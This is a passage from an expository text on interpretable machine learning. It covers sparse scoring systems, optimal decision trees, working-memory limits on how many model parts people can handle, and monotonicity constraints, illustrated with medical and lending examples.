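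Rudin and colleagues warn that this bias becomes severe in very sparse models, because such models need a very large penalty. Refitting the model on the remaining features undoes the shrinkage but can't restore a feature that the penalty wrongly removed. According to Ustun and Rudin, the L1 penalty is guaranteed to find the model with the fewest non-zero coefficients only under very restrictive conditions, which real data rarely meet.

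### Points in small whole numbers

Restricting coefficients to small whole numbers makes each part easier to use. On the sleep apnoea score, a patient who develops hypertension gains 4 points. If his body mass index is 33, he can see that getting it below 30 would lower his score by 2 points. Rudin and colleagues point out that this reasoning is much harder with points such as 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8.

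The easy way to get whole-number coefficients is to fit ordinary ones and round them, but this can remove small effects that add up. Rudin and colleagues give an example with coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others no larger than 0.31. Rounding leaves 5 and 6 and sets the rest to zero. If there were 20 small coefficients averaging 0.25, rounding would take 5 points off the score of a patient with all 20 of those features, about as much as the first feature contributes. They also imagine a doctor who builds a seizure score from about 70 clinical variables by applying an L1 penalty and rounding the coefficients. The score uses only one feature and predicts poorly.

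Integer programming avoids this by choosing the features and their whole-number points together. If it runs to completion, it finds the best score for the stated objective on the training data. Ustun and Rudin show that a suitable set of whole-number coefficients can match the training accuracy of any linear classifier. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the coefficients will be small, but in their experiments small ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Their later method, RiskSLIM, produced the 2HELPS2B score, which intensive care units use in treating critically ill patients. In 2021, RiskSLIM could handle thousands of cases and tens of variables within an hour. Rudin and colleagues consider that slow for a doctor who wants to adjust the constraints and rerun it several times.

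### Exact search for trees and rule lists

The usual method of growing a decision tree is *greedy*, meaning that it adds one split at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one. Rudin and colleagues compare a tree grown by CART, the classic greedy method, with one found by GOSDT, an exact method, on a standard test dataset called Monk 2. The GOSDT tree is smaller and more accurate, with 9 leaves and 73.15% of test cases right, compared with 16 leaves and 69.44% for the CART tree.

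One dataset is enough to prove that a greedy tree can be larger and less accurate than necessary, but not to show how large the gain usually is. A modeller whose greedy tree predicts badly can't tell from that tree whether every small tree would do badly or the method missed a good one, but can find out with exact search.

Finding an optimal tree can take a lot of computing time. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing one is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The number of possible trees grows quickly with depth. With 20 yes-no features, there are 7,220 ways to choose the splits of a full tree two levels deep, about 758 million for three levels and about 5 billion billion for four. Numerical features add to these numbers because each possible threshold becomes a separate yes-no feature. If the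 people in the data have 60 different ages, age alone gives 59 such features. Using fewer thresholds makes the search easier but may exclude the best tree.

Exact methods for decision trees rule out many candidates at once when none of them can be the best, as CORELS does for rule lists, and they reuse earlier work. Splitting on age and then on prior offences can produce the same group of people as splitting in the opposite order, so the computer needs to find the best subtree for that group only once. In 2021, the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-no features in about 10 minutes. Researchers are still trying to handle larger problems. For example, *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reduces the number of features and cases.

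As with CORELS, the proof of optimality applies only to the training data and the chosen objective, and here it also applies only to trees built from the candidate splits. Other trees may score just as well.

### How sparse models go wrong

To keep a model small, many methods first rank features by their individual association with the outcome and drop the weakest. This can leave the model too small for its problem. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that it removes features that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two biomarkers is high, and each is high in half of all people, independently of the other. Half of people have the disease whether their first biomarker is high or low, and the same is true for the second. Each biomarker looks useless alone, so the screening drops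 both, although together they predict the disease perfectly.

Krishnamoorthy tested a method that scores features in pairs on an artificial dataset with two informative pairs among 100 features. It reached an AUC of 0.960, against 0.878 for RuleFit. That dataset favoured the method, and RuleFit did slightly better on average across 40 datasets. On those 40 datasets, a version of Krishnamoorthy's method with 42 components averaged only 0.821, while the full versions averaged about 0.91 with about 120 components. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the small version also lacked the search for pairs.

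A modeller can check for this problem by training a flexible model on the same data and comparing the errors. It is also a warning sign if the error falls steeply when the penalty per part is lowered slightly. In the example above, five extra rules reduced the error by one percentage point. If they had reduced it by ten, the 3-rule list would have been too small.

Sparse methods can also choose arbitrarily among correlated features. In a breast cancer dataset that Krishnamoorthy used to test RPTE, the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei carry nearly the same information. He trained the model on 15 different splits of the data. Every version had rules about the size of the nuclei and the irregularity of their boundaries, but no exact combination of features appeared in more than 3 of the 15. Two rules from different splits, one using radius and the other perimeter, picked out almost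 exactly the same patients. A doctor who saw only one version might conclude that radius matters and perimeter doesn't. Retraining on resampled data reveals this problem because the features change while the predictions stay much the same.

Component counts can mislead when the components differ in complexity. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison on 40 datasets, RuleFit models averaged 131 components, and models from one version of his own method averaged 120. But RuleFit's rules typically had three or four conditions each, while his had at most two, so a reader had considerably more to check in a RuleFit model.

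The same comparison counted 3,273 table entries for the EBM and 1,708 leaves for XGBoost. By that measure, the EBM, an additive model, would be harder to inspect than XGBoost, a black box. This is hard to believe, because a reader can take in a hundred entries at a glance when they form one smooth curve, but not a hundred leaves from different trees. Krishnamoorthy concedes that the units are "not equally expressive" and treats the count as an approximation. A claim that one model is 14 or 28 times smaller than another therefore means little unless their parts are of the same kind.

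Even a modest number of readable rules can be hard to interpret together. Krishnamoorthy's paper on RPTE gives an example from a model fitted to hepatitis data with FIGS, another method that adds up small trees. One rule adds 0.192 to the score if bilirubin is at most 13.5 and albumin at most 28.5. A second subtracts 0.022 if bilirubin is at most 16.5 and albumin at most 28.5. The two apply to almost the same patients, so a doctor can't learn from either rule alone how these measurements affect the score. For most of these patients, the combined effect is 0.170. In a RuleFit model for classifying crabs, as many as 35 rules applied to a single crab. It is therefore useful to check how many rules apply to a typical case and whether any overlapping rules have opposite signs.

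RPTE avoids much of this by letting each original feature appear in only one tree. Each case reaches one leaf per tree, so the trees' contributions don't overlap. Rule lists avoid it because only one rule decides each case, but each later rule depends on all the earlier ones. The last rule of a 20-rule list applies only to people who didn't match any of the first 19, so a reader who looks at it alone will misjudge whom it covers. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that his counts measure how many conditions there are to check, not the mental effort of checking them, and he didn't test RPTE on human readers.

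### Why a sparser model may not be more interpretable

Rudin and colleagues, who promote sparse models, cite Elomaa and Freitas for the view that people resist explanations that seem too simple for a complex subject. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) treat sparsity as one of several desirable properties, including additivity, smoothness and monotonicity. They rate a decision tree four stars out of four for explaining a single prediction but two and a half for explaining the model as a whole. The ratings are their own judgements, not results from studies of users.

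Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger but more familiar model. This fits a warning from Rüping, which Ustun and Rudin cite, that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. As a contrasting example, he gives "rhinoceroses can fly", which is easy to understand but which nobody would believe. Doctors may likewise not believe a three-line score that contradicts their experience.

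This preference is weak evidence that experts understand the larger model better. A doctor might approve of a model because it lists all the familiar risk factors, yet be unable to work out a prediction from it. Still, the doctor can check how the model uses the familiar factors it includes. If a score for lung disease leaves out smoking, the doctor can't tell whether smoking added nothing or whether another feature, such as a chronic cough, already provided the same information.

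As a compromise for loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest building several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for history of default, and combining their results in a larger one. In healthcare and criminal justice, though, they think sparsity is often necessary because practitioners may have to memorise the model.

When nobody has to memorise the model, they recommend using the sparse optimum as a baseline that shows how small a model can be at a given accuracy. If 8 rules give an error of 30.0%, the team can add a ninth that the doctors expect to see and measure the error again. If the error stays at 30.0%, the only drawback of the extra rule is one more line to read.

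## Human cognitive capacity: how many parts a person can handle

As a model gains rules, it eventually has more than a person can handle. Rudin considers sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for tables of data because people can handle "at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once", a figure she takes from psychology. She doesn't set a maximum size for models, but a designer could easily read one into the figure, such as nine rules or nine coefficients.

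That step relies on the assumptions that people have a fixed limit of about seven items and that a person reading a model must hold all its parts in mind at once. Psychologists have disputed the first assumption for decades, and many now favour a limit nearer four. The second assumption matters more than whether the limit is four or seven, because it is true for only some ways of using a model.

### What Miller measured

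The figure of seven goes back to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed experiments on several abilities. One was *absolute judgement*, the ability to identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it against. In one experiment, listeners heard tones one at a time and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of alternatives a person can tell apart. The limit for pitch was about 2.5 bits, or roughly six tones. Across all the simple stimuli he reviewed, such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, the average was about 6.5 categories, with a range from 3 to 15.

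*Memory span* is the number of items a person can repeat back after one presentation. It is about seven for decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or about 23 bits in total. In an experiment by Hayes, people recalled about nine binary digits, at 1 bit each, and five random English words, at about 10 bits each. Each word carried ten times as much information as a binary digit, but the span fell by less than half. If memory had a fixed limit in bits, as absolute judgement does, people would have recalled 23 binary digits but only two or three words. Miller concluded that memory span depends on the number of *chunks*, meaning familiar units such as a digit or a word, and hardly at all on how much information each one contains.

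Miller calls it "a fundamental mistake" to treat limits such as memory span and absolute judgement as aspects of one process, and he suspects that the number seven recurs in them by coincidence. Memory span could be relevant to the number of parts in a model, while absolute judgement is relevant to inputs that a person has to rate. For example, a nurse who must grade a patient's breathlessness from 1 to 10 may not be able to tell that many levels apart.

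People can distinguish more things by making crude judgements about several properties at once than by making a fine judgement about one. Listeners who made a yes-or-no decision on each of eight properties of a sound could distinguish about 120 kinds. If this carries over from sounds to symptoms, a nurse might give more reliable information through several yes-or-no features than through one finely graded scale, though the extra features would make the model less sparse.

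### From seven chunks to four

Someone who hears a phone number can repeat it silently or group its digits, so seven recalled digits may be only three or four chunks. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) therefore looked for experiments that prevent rehearsal and grouping. Some researchers showed people more items than they had time to rehearse. Others had people repeat a single word while the items appeared, or looked for the number of items at which answers suddenly became slower or less accurate. Cowan concludes that the underlying limit averages about four chunks, with a range of three to five. His later review, *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), gives the same range for young adults, so the figure may not hold for an older judge or consultant.

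Psychologists still disagree about the limits of working memory. Cowan himself lists seven opposing views, including that elapsed time limits memory and that different types of material have separate limits. *A balancing act of the brain* reports test scores and brain scans that suggest capacity can reach about seven items. It proposes that adults normally work with four or five and have a reserve that takes them up to seven. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers increasingly agree that limited attention restricts working memory, but they still debate how to define and measure that limit. The range of three to five items still has support, and the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* repeats it in a report on a November 2024 meeting. Cowan's research inspired that meeting, though, so the report is weak evidence of what his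 critics now think.

The kind of mistake people make is also relevant to models. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving a word that wasn't on it. He concludes that longer lists impair memory for *bindings*, the temporary links between items and their context, but not memory for the items themselves.

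A doctor who has just learned the sleep apnoea score might make a similar mistake. She could remember that it uses age, hypertension and body mass index, and that it gives 4, 4 and 2 points, but assign the 2 points to hypertension. A score that gave every feature one point would prevent this mistake. Oberauer tested word lists, not medical scores, so this is only a plausible extension of his result.

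### Relations among several variables

Understanding a model differs from recalling a list of words because the effect of one feature in a model may depend on the others. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed defining capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process, rather than by the number of items, as earlier accounts had. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, later connected the two approaches, suggesting that the limit on how many items a person can keep active in memory is related to the limit on how many relationships between items a person can reason about.

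The best-known test of the limit on relations uses statistical *interactions*, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose late payments raise the risk of default by 20 percentage points for borrowers with a short credit history and by 5 points for those with a long one. The 15-point gap between these effects is a two-way interaction. If the gap is 15 points for renters but 5 for homeowners, there is a three-way interaction. If that contrast between renters and homeowners differs between new and existing customers, there is a four-way interaction. When each variable has two values, a bar graph of the two-way case has 4 bars, and each further variable doubles the number, to 8, 16 and 32.

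Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. They chose interactions because nobody can get the answer from a subset of the variables, which makes the problem hard to split into easier pieces. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), thirty academics received sets of bar graphs with incomplete descriptions of the interactions and had to complete each description to match the graphs.

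Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the academics did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. One of them said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his team conclude that four variables are at the limit of what people can process together.

This is stronger evidence about models than any memory test, because the participants had the data in graphs and didn't need to memorise it. They still couldn't work out how five variables acted together. The wording of such problems may even make them easier. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a later version of the task, about buying cakes, with statements such as "People prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes". A statement like this turns the difference between two bars into a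 single idea, a preference, before the reader relates it to anything else.

Thirty academics are a small sample. They probably have more practice with graphs than most loan officers, so other readers may reach their limit sooner. A different display might make the same interaction easier to see. Still, the drop to chance is hard to dismiss, and a designer would need good evidence before assuming that users can follow a five-way interaction.

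### How expertise changes the count

Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. His example is the twelve-letter string "fbicbsibmirs", which someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can remember as four chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the idea to machine learning, writing that a user's experience affects which chunks the user has.

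Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients with suspected meningitis will need intensive care. This invented model has ten features:

- headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light
- a slow pulse, high blood pressure and irregular breathing
- fever, a high white-cell count and a high level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation
- age

A hospital administrator sees ten separate items. An experienced doctor recognises the first line as irritation of the membranes around the brain, the second as a sign of rising pressure inside the skull, and the third as inflammation. Age is the fourth unit. Another doctor may associate fever and inflammation so closely with the first group that she merges them, leaving three units. The same model is therefore well above Cowan's limit for the administrator but within it for both doctors.

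Grouping parts together hides how they relate, which *Planning Following Stroke* explains using velocity. Velocity relates distance to time, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. That reduces the mental load and is enough for knowing the current speed. But while he thinks of it as one number, he can't work out how it would change if the same distance took longer.

The doctor who reads three signs as "rising pressure" runs a similar risk. Suppose the model adds 3 points for a slow pulse and 2 for irregular breathing but subtracts 1 for high blood pressure. If she treats the signs as one unit, she is likely to assume that all three raise the score. Her chunk helps her understand the model only to the extent that the coefficients match it. Designers who rely on expert knowledge to make a long model manageable should check for coefficients that conflict with the experts' groupings.

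They also can't expect a short briefing to create new chunks. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to recode binary digits. For example, a person can split 101000100111001110 into groups of three and rename each group with a digit from 0 to 7, which gives 504716. Twenty people studied schemes like this for five or ten minutes. All the schemes increased how many binary digits they could recall, but by less than the researchers expected, apparently because people lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. After long practice, Smith could recall about 40 binary digits, compared with a normal span of nine. Headings that group a model's features may therefore help somewhat, but users will benefit most from groups they already know well.

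### From memory span to model size

A limit of seven or four parts may not apply to a printed model, because people can look at it while they use it. Cowan excludes experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, since people can report some of them and then look again for more. His figure of four therefore doesn't describe how many rules a loan officer can handle with the list on her desk.

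Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, puts the point into a formula. He is the chief scientist of a company's AI laboratory, and he writes about people who analyse data through a chat window, where earlier results scroll out of sight. He defines overload as

$$O = \max(0, \; m - v - W)$$

where $m$ is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, $v$ is the number in view and $W$ is working-memory capacity, which he sets at about 4. If an analysis needs eight items and the window shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If four are in view, it is zero. In the same way, a person who needs all of an eight-rule list would have an overload of 4 if a colleague read it out over the phone, and none if it was printed on one page.

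Reddy offers no experimental data and calls his numbers illustrative. The basic formula also treats all items as equal and ignores the relations between them. It would give zero overload for a five-way interaction shown in full on one page, even though Halford's academics did no better than chance on a similar task.

People can also read many models in steps, which *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation. A doctor working through the sleep apnoea score needs only the running total and the next line at each step. A score with 50 lines would take about ten times as long and give more chances for mistakes, but no single step would be harder. Someone applying a printed list of 20 rules needs to remember only that no rule has fitted so far.

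Other models are harder to work through in steps because the reader has to remember intermediate results. Cowan notes that storing such results uses the same capacity as storing items, which helps explain why people struggle to compare each item in a series with the one three places earlier. A reader without pencil and paper must remember the three intermediate values of the lender's small neural network until the last step. A points score with 10 features would be easier to apply, although it has twice as many inputs.

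These objections are much weaker for models that people use without a printout. Arguing for sparsity, Rudin and colleagues pointed out that staff in healthcare and criminal justice may have to memorise the model. Even then, working memory is only part of the explanation, because people can also use long-term memory, which has no comparable limit. That is how most people can recite all 26 letters of the alphabet, and a doctor who has used a 12-item score every day for a year may know it equally well. The limit of a few chunks matters more while she is learning the score, or when she has to compare several of its parts in her head.

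Time pressure is another reason to keep models small. Halford told the university that a worker with too many variables to consider, such as someone coordinating fire-fighting, may become unable to continue, or may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. A graph-reading experiment can't show this, but the same could happen in a hospital. A nurse who is short of time might check only the three items of a 12-item score that she thinks matter most. She would then be using a different model, whose accuracy nobody had measured.

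Rudin also argues that sparse models let people see how variables act jointly, not just one at a time. The 2005 experiment supports her, because participants struggled even with the graphs in front of them. But it supports a limit on how many interacting features people can handle, not on how many features a model contains. For example, a tree with 5 features, where the effect of each depends on the other four, is sparser than an additive model with 30 features and no interactions. Yet a reader can see the effect of late payments from a single curve in the additive model, while in the tree that effect may vary across 16 combinations of the other features, if each has two values. Räz separates the number of inputs from the dependence between them, which fits this evidence better than a single count of parts.

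### What a designer can conclude

Psychological research doesn't set a maximum number of terms for a printed model that people apply one line at a time. The limit depends on how much time they have and what errors they can tolerate. If people must work from memory with a model they have just learned, about four chunks is a more cautious target than seven. The designer should count chunks as the users see them. Cowan notes that people recall the items within a chunk in quick succession and pause between chunks, so a designer may be able to identify the chunks by asking a few doctors to recite the meningitis model and listening for the pauses.

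Three features is a sensible maximum for an interaction that users have to explain, since performance had already dropped at four. Some larger interactions are still easy to understand. For example, a model might predict disease whenever an odd number of four markers are high. This is a four-way interaction because the effect of each marker depends on the other three, but one sentence describes it completely, and users can apply it by counting the high markers. A large number of interacting features therefore suggests that a model may be too hard to understand, but doesn't prove it.

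The same limit doesn't translate directly into a maximum rule length. A rule might predict default if a borrower has more than two late payments, a low income, a short credit history and no property. A loan officer can check these four conditions one after another and stop at the first that fails. A four-condition rule of the form "A or B, but not both C and D" would be harder to apply, because she would have to remember the result of the first half while working out the second. To understand why the first rule's four conditions together predict default when any three don't, she would have to consider all four at once. A maximum of three or four conditions per rule is a reasonable precaution, but no experiment described here establishes it.

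It is also unclear which parts of a model correspond to the items in a memory experiment. The Florida list has three rules, which is within Cowan's average of four, but it has five conditions and seven numbers (counting each end of an age range separately), which are both above it. A judge who has read the list many times may handle "man aged 18 to 20" as a single chunk, while a defendant seeing it for the first time may have to deal with the sex and both ages separately. We can't tell from memory research which count will predict how hard either of them finds the list, so a designer has to test it on readers like them.

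## Monotonicity: fixing the direction in which an input acts

People struggle to work out how five features act together, but they can still know the direction in which each one affects the output. For example, a lender can make its model *monotone* in late payments, which guarantees that one more late payment, with the other features held fixed, never lowers an applicant's predicted risk.

For a single feature, a function $f$ is monotone increasing if $f(a) \le f(b)$ whenever $a \le b$. The output can stay level but never fall. For several features, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, compare whole cases. They write $\mathbf{a} \le \mathbf{b}$ if case $\mathbf{a}$ is no higher than case $\mathbf{b}$ on any feature. A classifier $\kappa$ is monotone if

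$$\mathbf{a} \le \mathbf{b} \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{a}) \preccurlyeq \kappa(\mathbf{b})$$

where $\preccurlyeq$ ranks the classes, for a lender with "approve" below "refuse". A feature that lowers risk, such as income, fits the definition once the modeller reverses its scale.

*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) defines monotonicity by changing one feature while the rest stay fixed. This is equivalent to comparing two inputs $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ where $\mathbf{b}$ is at least as high on every feature, because we can get from $\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{b}$ by raising one feature at a time, and the output never falls along the way. Under either definition, monotonicity alone doesn't determine how two cases rank when their differences push the output in opposite directions. For example, if Ann has more late payments than Ben but also a higher income, either of them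 could be riskier. A modeller can also constrain some features and leave others free.

### What a reader can infer

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and late payments, each divided into 10 levels, and approves or refuses everyone in the same cell of the resulting 10 by 10 grid. Without restrictions on the model, someone who learns the decision for one cell can infer nothing about the other 99. If the model is monotone, a refusal at income level 4 and late-payment level 3 means that everyone with the same or lower income and the same or more late payments is also refused. That covers 4 income levels and 8 late-payment levels, or 32 of the 100 cells.

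There are about $10^{30}$ ways to fill in the grid, but only 184,756 of them are monotone. A reader can write down any monotone grid as 10 numbers, namely the highest late-payment level the lender accepts at each income level.

The restriction is just as severe for yes-or-no features. Four of them have 16 combinations of values, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions, of which 168 are monotone increasing. The rule that predicts disease when an odd number of four markers are high is not one of the 168, because a second high marker turns a positive prediction into a negative one. Monotonicity excludes every interaction that reverses the direction of a feature's effect, but it allows interactions that change only the effect's size. For example, late payments can raise the risk by 20 percentage points for one group and 5 for another.

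These gains shrink as the number of features grows. With ten features of 10 levels each, a refusal in the middle of every scale determines the decision for only about 0.1% of possible inputs ($0.5^{10}$). Even eight yes-or-no features allow about $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ monotone functions. A reader therefore learns most from monotonicity when the model is also sparse.

Knowing the direction in which an input acts helps a refused loan applicant even when the model is large. If the lender's 20-level tree is monotone in late payments, she can tell that fewer late payments won't hurt her chances, and she doesn't need to trace a new branch.

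Knowing the direction in which an input acts doesn't tell a person how much changing it would affect the prediction. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a logistic regression in which one more unit of a feature multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 5. That raises a predicted risk of 10% to about 36%, and a risk of 25% to about 63%. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 50%, only the second person crosses it, though both could see from the sign of the coefficient that their risk would rise. In the paper's study of 36 participants, skilled people couldn't reliably reproduce what small models of this kind do, even with the coefficients in front of them.

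### How modellers impose it

In a linear model, the sign of a feature's coefficient determines the direction in which the feature acts, so constraining the sign fixes the direction. Ustun and Rudin let the user sort features into three groups, whose coefficients must be non-negative, must be non-positive, or can have either sign. All coefficients are whole numbers up to some maximum size. Zero is always allowed, so a constrained feature can still drop out of the model. The constraints also reduce the number of models to search. With ten features and coefficients from −10 to 10, fixing every sign cuts the number of combinations from about 16.7 trillion to about 26 billion.

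Trees need more care, because a split that satisfies monotonicity can violate it after later splits. Suppose a tree first splits on late payments and predicts a default risk of 10% for borrowers with three or fewer and 20% for the rest. A second split then divides the first group by income, predicting 25% for low earners and 5% for high earners. A low earner's predicted risk now falls from 25% to 20% when she goes from three late payments to four.

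To prevent this, software can reject any split that moves predictions in the wrong direction and bound the predictions below each split it accepts. Here the midpoint, 15%, would be a ceiling for every later prediction on the first side and a floor on the second. The midpoint is convenient but stricter than necessary, since a ceiling of 20% would have been enough as long as the second side stayed at 20%. Boosted-tree models such as XGBoost sum the outputs of many trees, and a sum of monotone trees is monotone.

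A *lattice*, or interpolated look-up table, stores one output for each point on a grid of feature values and interpolates between them. To make it monotone, the modeller requires each stored value to be at least as high as the value one step lower along each feature. A 10 by 10 table needs 180 such comparisons. Linear interpolation along each feature then preserves this order between grid points. The method suits small sets of features because the table grows exponentially with the number of features. Even with two grid points per feature, 20 features need more than a million stored values.

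For neural networks, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez follow earlier work in restricting the weights. The effect of unit $j$ in one layer on unit $i$ in the next is

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(k+1)}}{\partial h_j^{(k)}} = \sigma'(\cdot)\, W_{ij}^{(k)}$$

where $W_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the weight between them and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The usual nonlinear functions never slope downwards, so the effect can't be negative if the weight isn't. Replacing each weight with its exponential guarantees this, since a weight of −2, for example, becomes about 0.14. A stack of such layers is also monotone. This too is stricter than necessary, because two negative weights in succession would also produce an upward effect.

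All these methods guarantee that the finished model is monotone, so the modeller does not have to test it afterwards, which can be hard. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) notes that monotonicity is generally difficult to decide for classifiers based on Bayesian networks, which link variables through conditional probabilities.

### Exact explanations of a model nobody can read

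Some exact explanations also take little computation when a model is monotonic. Marques-Silva and colleagues look for a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee.

Their example is a formula for student grades. The final score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional research project. A score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5 and gets an A.

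The algorithm takes one feature at a time and tries its lowest and highest possible values. With 0 for the quiz the student would get a C, so the quiz stays in the explanation. With 0 for the exam she would get an E, so the exam stays too. With either 0 or 10 for homework she still gets an A. Because the formula is monotone, every mark in between must also give an A, so the algorithm drops homework from the explanation. It then drops the project for the same reason. The resulting explanation is that 10 in both the quiz and the exam guarantees an A.

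This method runs the classifier twice per feature, eight times in all, and works for any model that is monotone in every feature, even one whose inner workings are secret. Without monotonicity, getting the same prediction at both extremes would not guarantee that prediction for the marks in between.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a post-hoc method that searches for a rule under which the prediction usually holds. Their method ran the classifier 24 times on bankruptcy data and 16 times on diabetes data, while Anchor ran it 1,217 and 2,967 times. The explanations were about the same length, but in 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases, some possible inputs satisfied Anchor's rule and got a different prediction.

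This qualifies Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations of black boxes, because here the explanation of a single prediction is certain to be right even though nobody can read the model. But that certainty comes from a restriction on the model's form, which supports her view that constraints matter during training.

The comparison also used favourable data. One dataset became monotone only after a case was removed, and the other was a monotone subset of a larger one. Some of the counterexamples to Anchor's rules may be combinations of values that no real company or patient has.

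A correct explanation may also be one of many. The diabetes cases had an average of 5.64 minimal explanations each, and the one a reader gets depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the features. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed every minimal explanation for the cases they tried, but proved that doing so is computationally hard in general.

### Whether experts accept monotone rules

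Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained rule lists to detect early dementia from age, sex, years of education and answers to two standard memory tests. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street, even though the last two conditions are signs of impairment.

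The learning program, FOCL, chose such conditions partly by accident. It picks one condition at a time, and by the end of a rule only a few patients are left, so a meaningless pattern can look informative. Several conditions may also be equally good statistically, and nothing in the program favors the one that makes medical sense. Sparsity helped only partly. Shortening the lists cut the average number of conditions from 18.63 to 4.65, but an average of 2.13 of the remaining conditions still pointed the wrong way.

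Pazzani and colleagues then specified the direction in which each of these features could act. More errors and greater age could count only towards impairment, and more education only towards being normal. FOCL excluded any condition that broke these limits. Over 50 random splits of the data, the constrained lists averaged 90.7% accuracy and the unconstrained ones 90.6%.

To find out whether doctors would care, they printed 16 lists of each kind on separate sheets and showed them to two neurologists in random order. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, while the second was not involved in it.

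| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| First neurologist | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The second neurologist's ratings are better evidence because he or she didn't know what the researchers hoped to find. The ratings were also more strongly correlated with violations than with the number of conditions. For the second neurologist, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.02 in absolute value, so the length of a list made almost no difference. All the lists were short, though, so the result might not hold for lists with 20 conditions.

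*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018) reports a similar study on screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

These studies measured acceptance, although Pazzani and colleagues describe their result as one about comprehensibility. A neurologist can follow the rule about the date and the nearby street and say what it predicts for any patient. The low rating probably shows that the neurologist understood the rule and thought it was wrong. To measure understanding, the researchers would have had to ask the neurologists to make predictions from the lists or find errors in them, and they did neither. A rating of 2.38 is still low, so correct directions were far from enough to make the second neurologist want to use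 the lists.

Acceptance still matters, because a model doesn't help a hospital if its doctors ignore it. And when two models are equally accurate, as they are here, the hospital can use the one that is consistent with medical knowledge without losing accuracy.

### When the direction is wrong

Experts can often state a direction when they can't give a number. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* gives the example that higher blood pressure increases the risk of a heart attack. Such knowledge is especially valuable when there are few past cases. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) explain in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* that a learning algorithm then needs more domain knowledge to reduce the range of models it has to consider. But few cases also provide little evidence to expose a mistake in that knowledge.

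One mistake is to impose a single direction on a U-shaped relation. In intensive care, both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. Suppose that equal numbers of patients have low, normal and high pressure, and that their risks of death are 8%, 2% and 8%. If the predicted risk must never decrease as pressure rises, the best fit by squared error is 5%, 5% and 8%. This understates the risk for patients with low pressure and overstates it for those with normal pressure, and a nurse can't tell from the predictions that the two groups differ. The modeller can avoid this by leaving the feature unconstrained or by replacing it with the distance from a healthy value, since risk rises with that distance.

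Directions can also reverse once other features are held fixed. Consider 2,000 invented borrowers:

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10% of 900 default | 15% of 100 default |
| High income | 2% of 100 default | 4% of 900 default |
| Everyone | 9.2% default | 5.1% default |

People with large loans default less often overall because most of them have high incomes, but within each income group they default more often than people with small loans. Monotonicity describes how the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay fixed, so in a model that includes income, risk should rise with loan size. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row might require it to fall. Under that constraint, a model that predicts one rate per cell would do best by ignoring loan size and predicting 10.5% for low earners and 3.8% for high earners.

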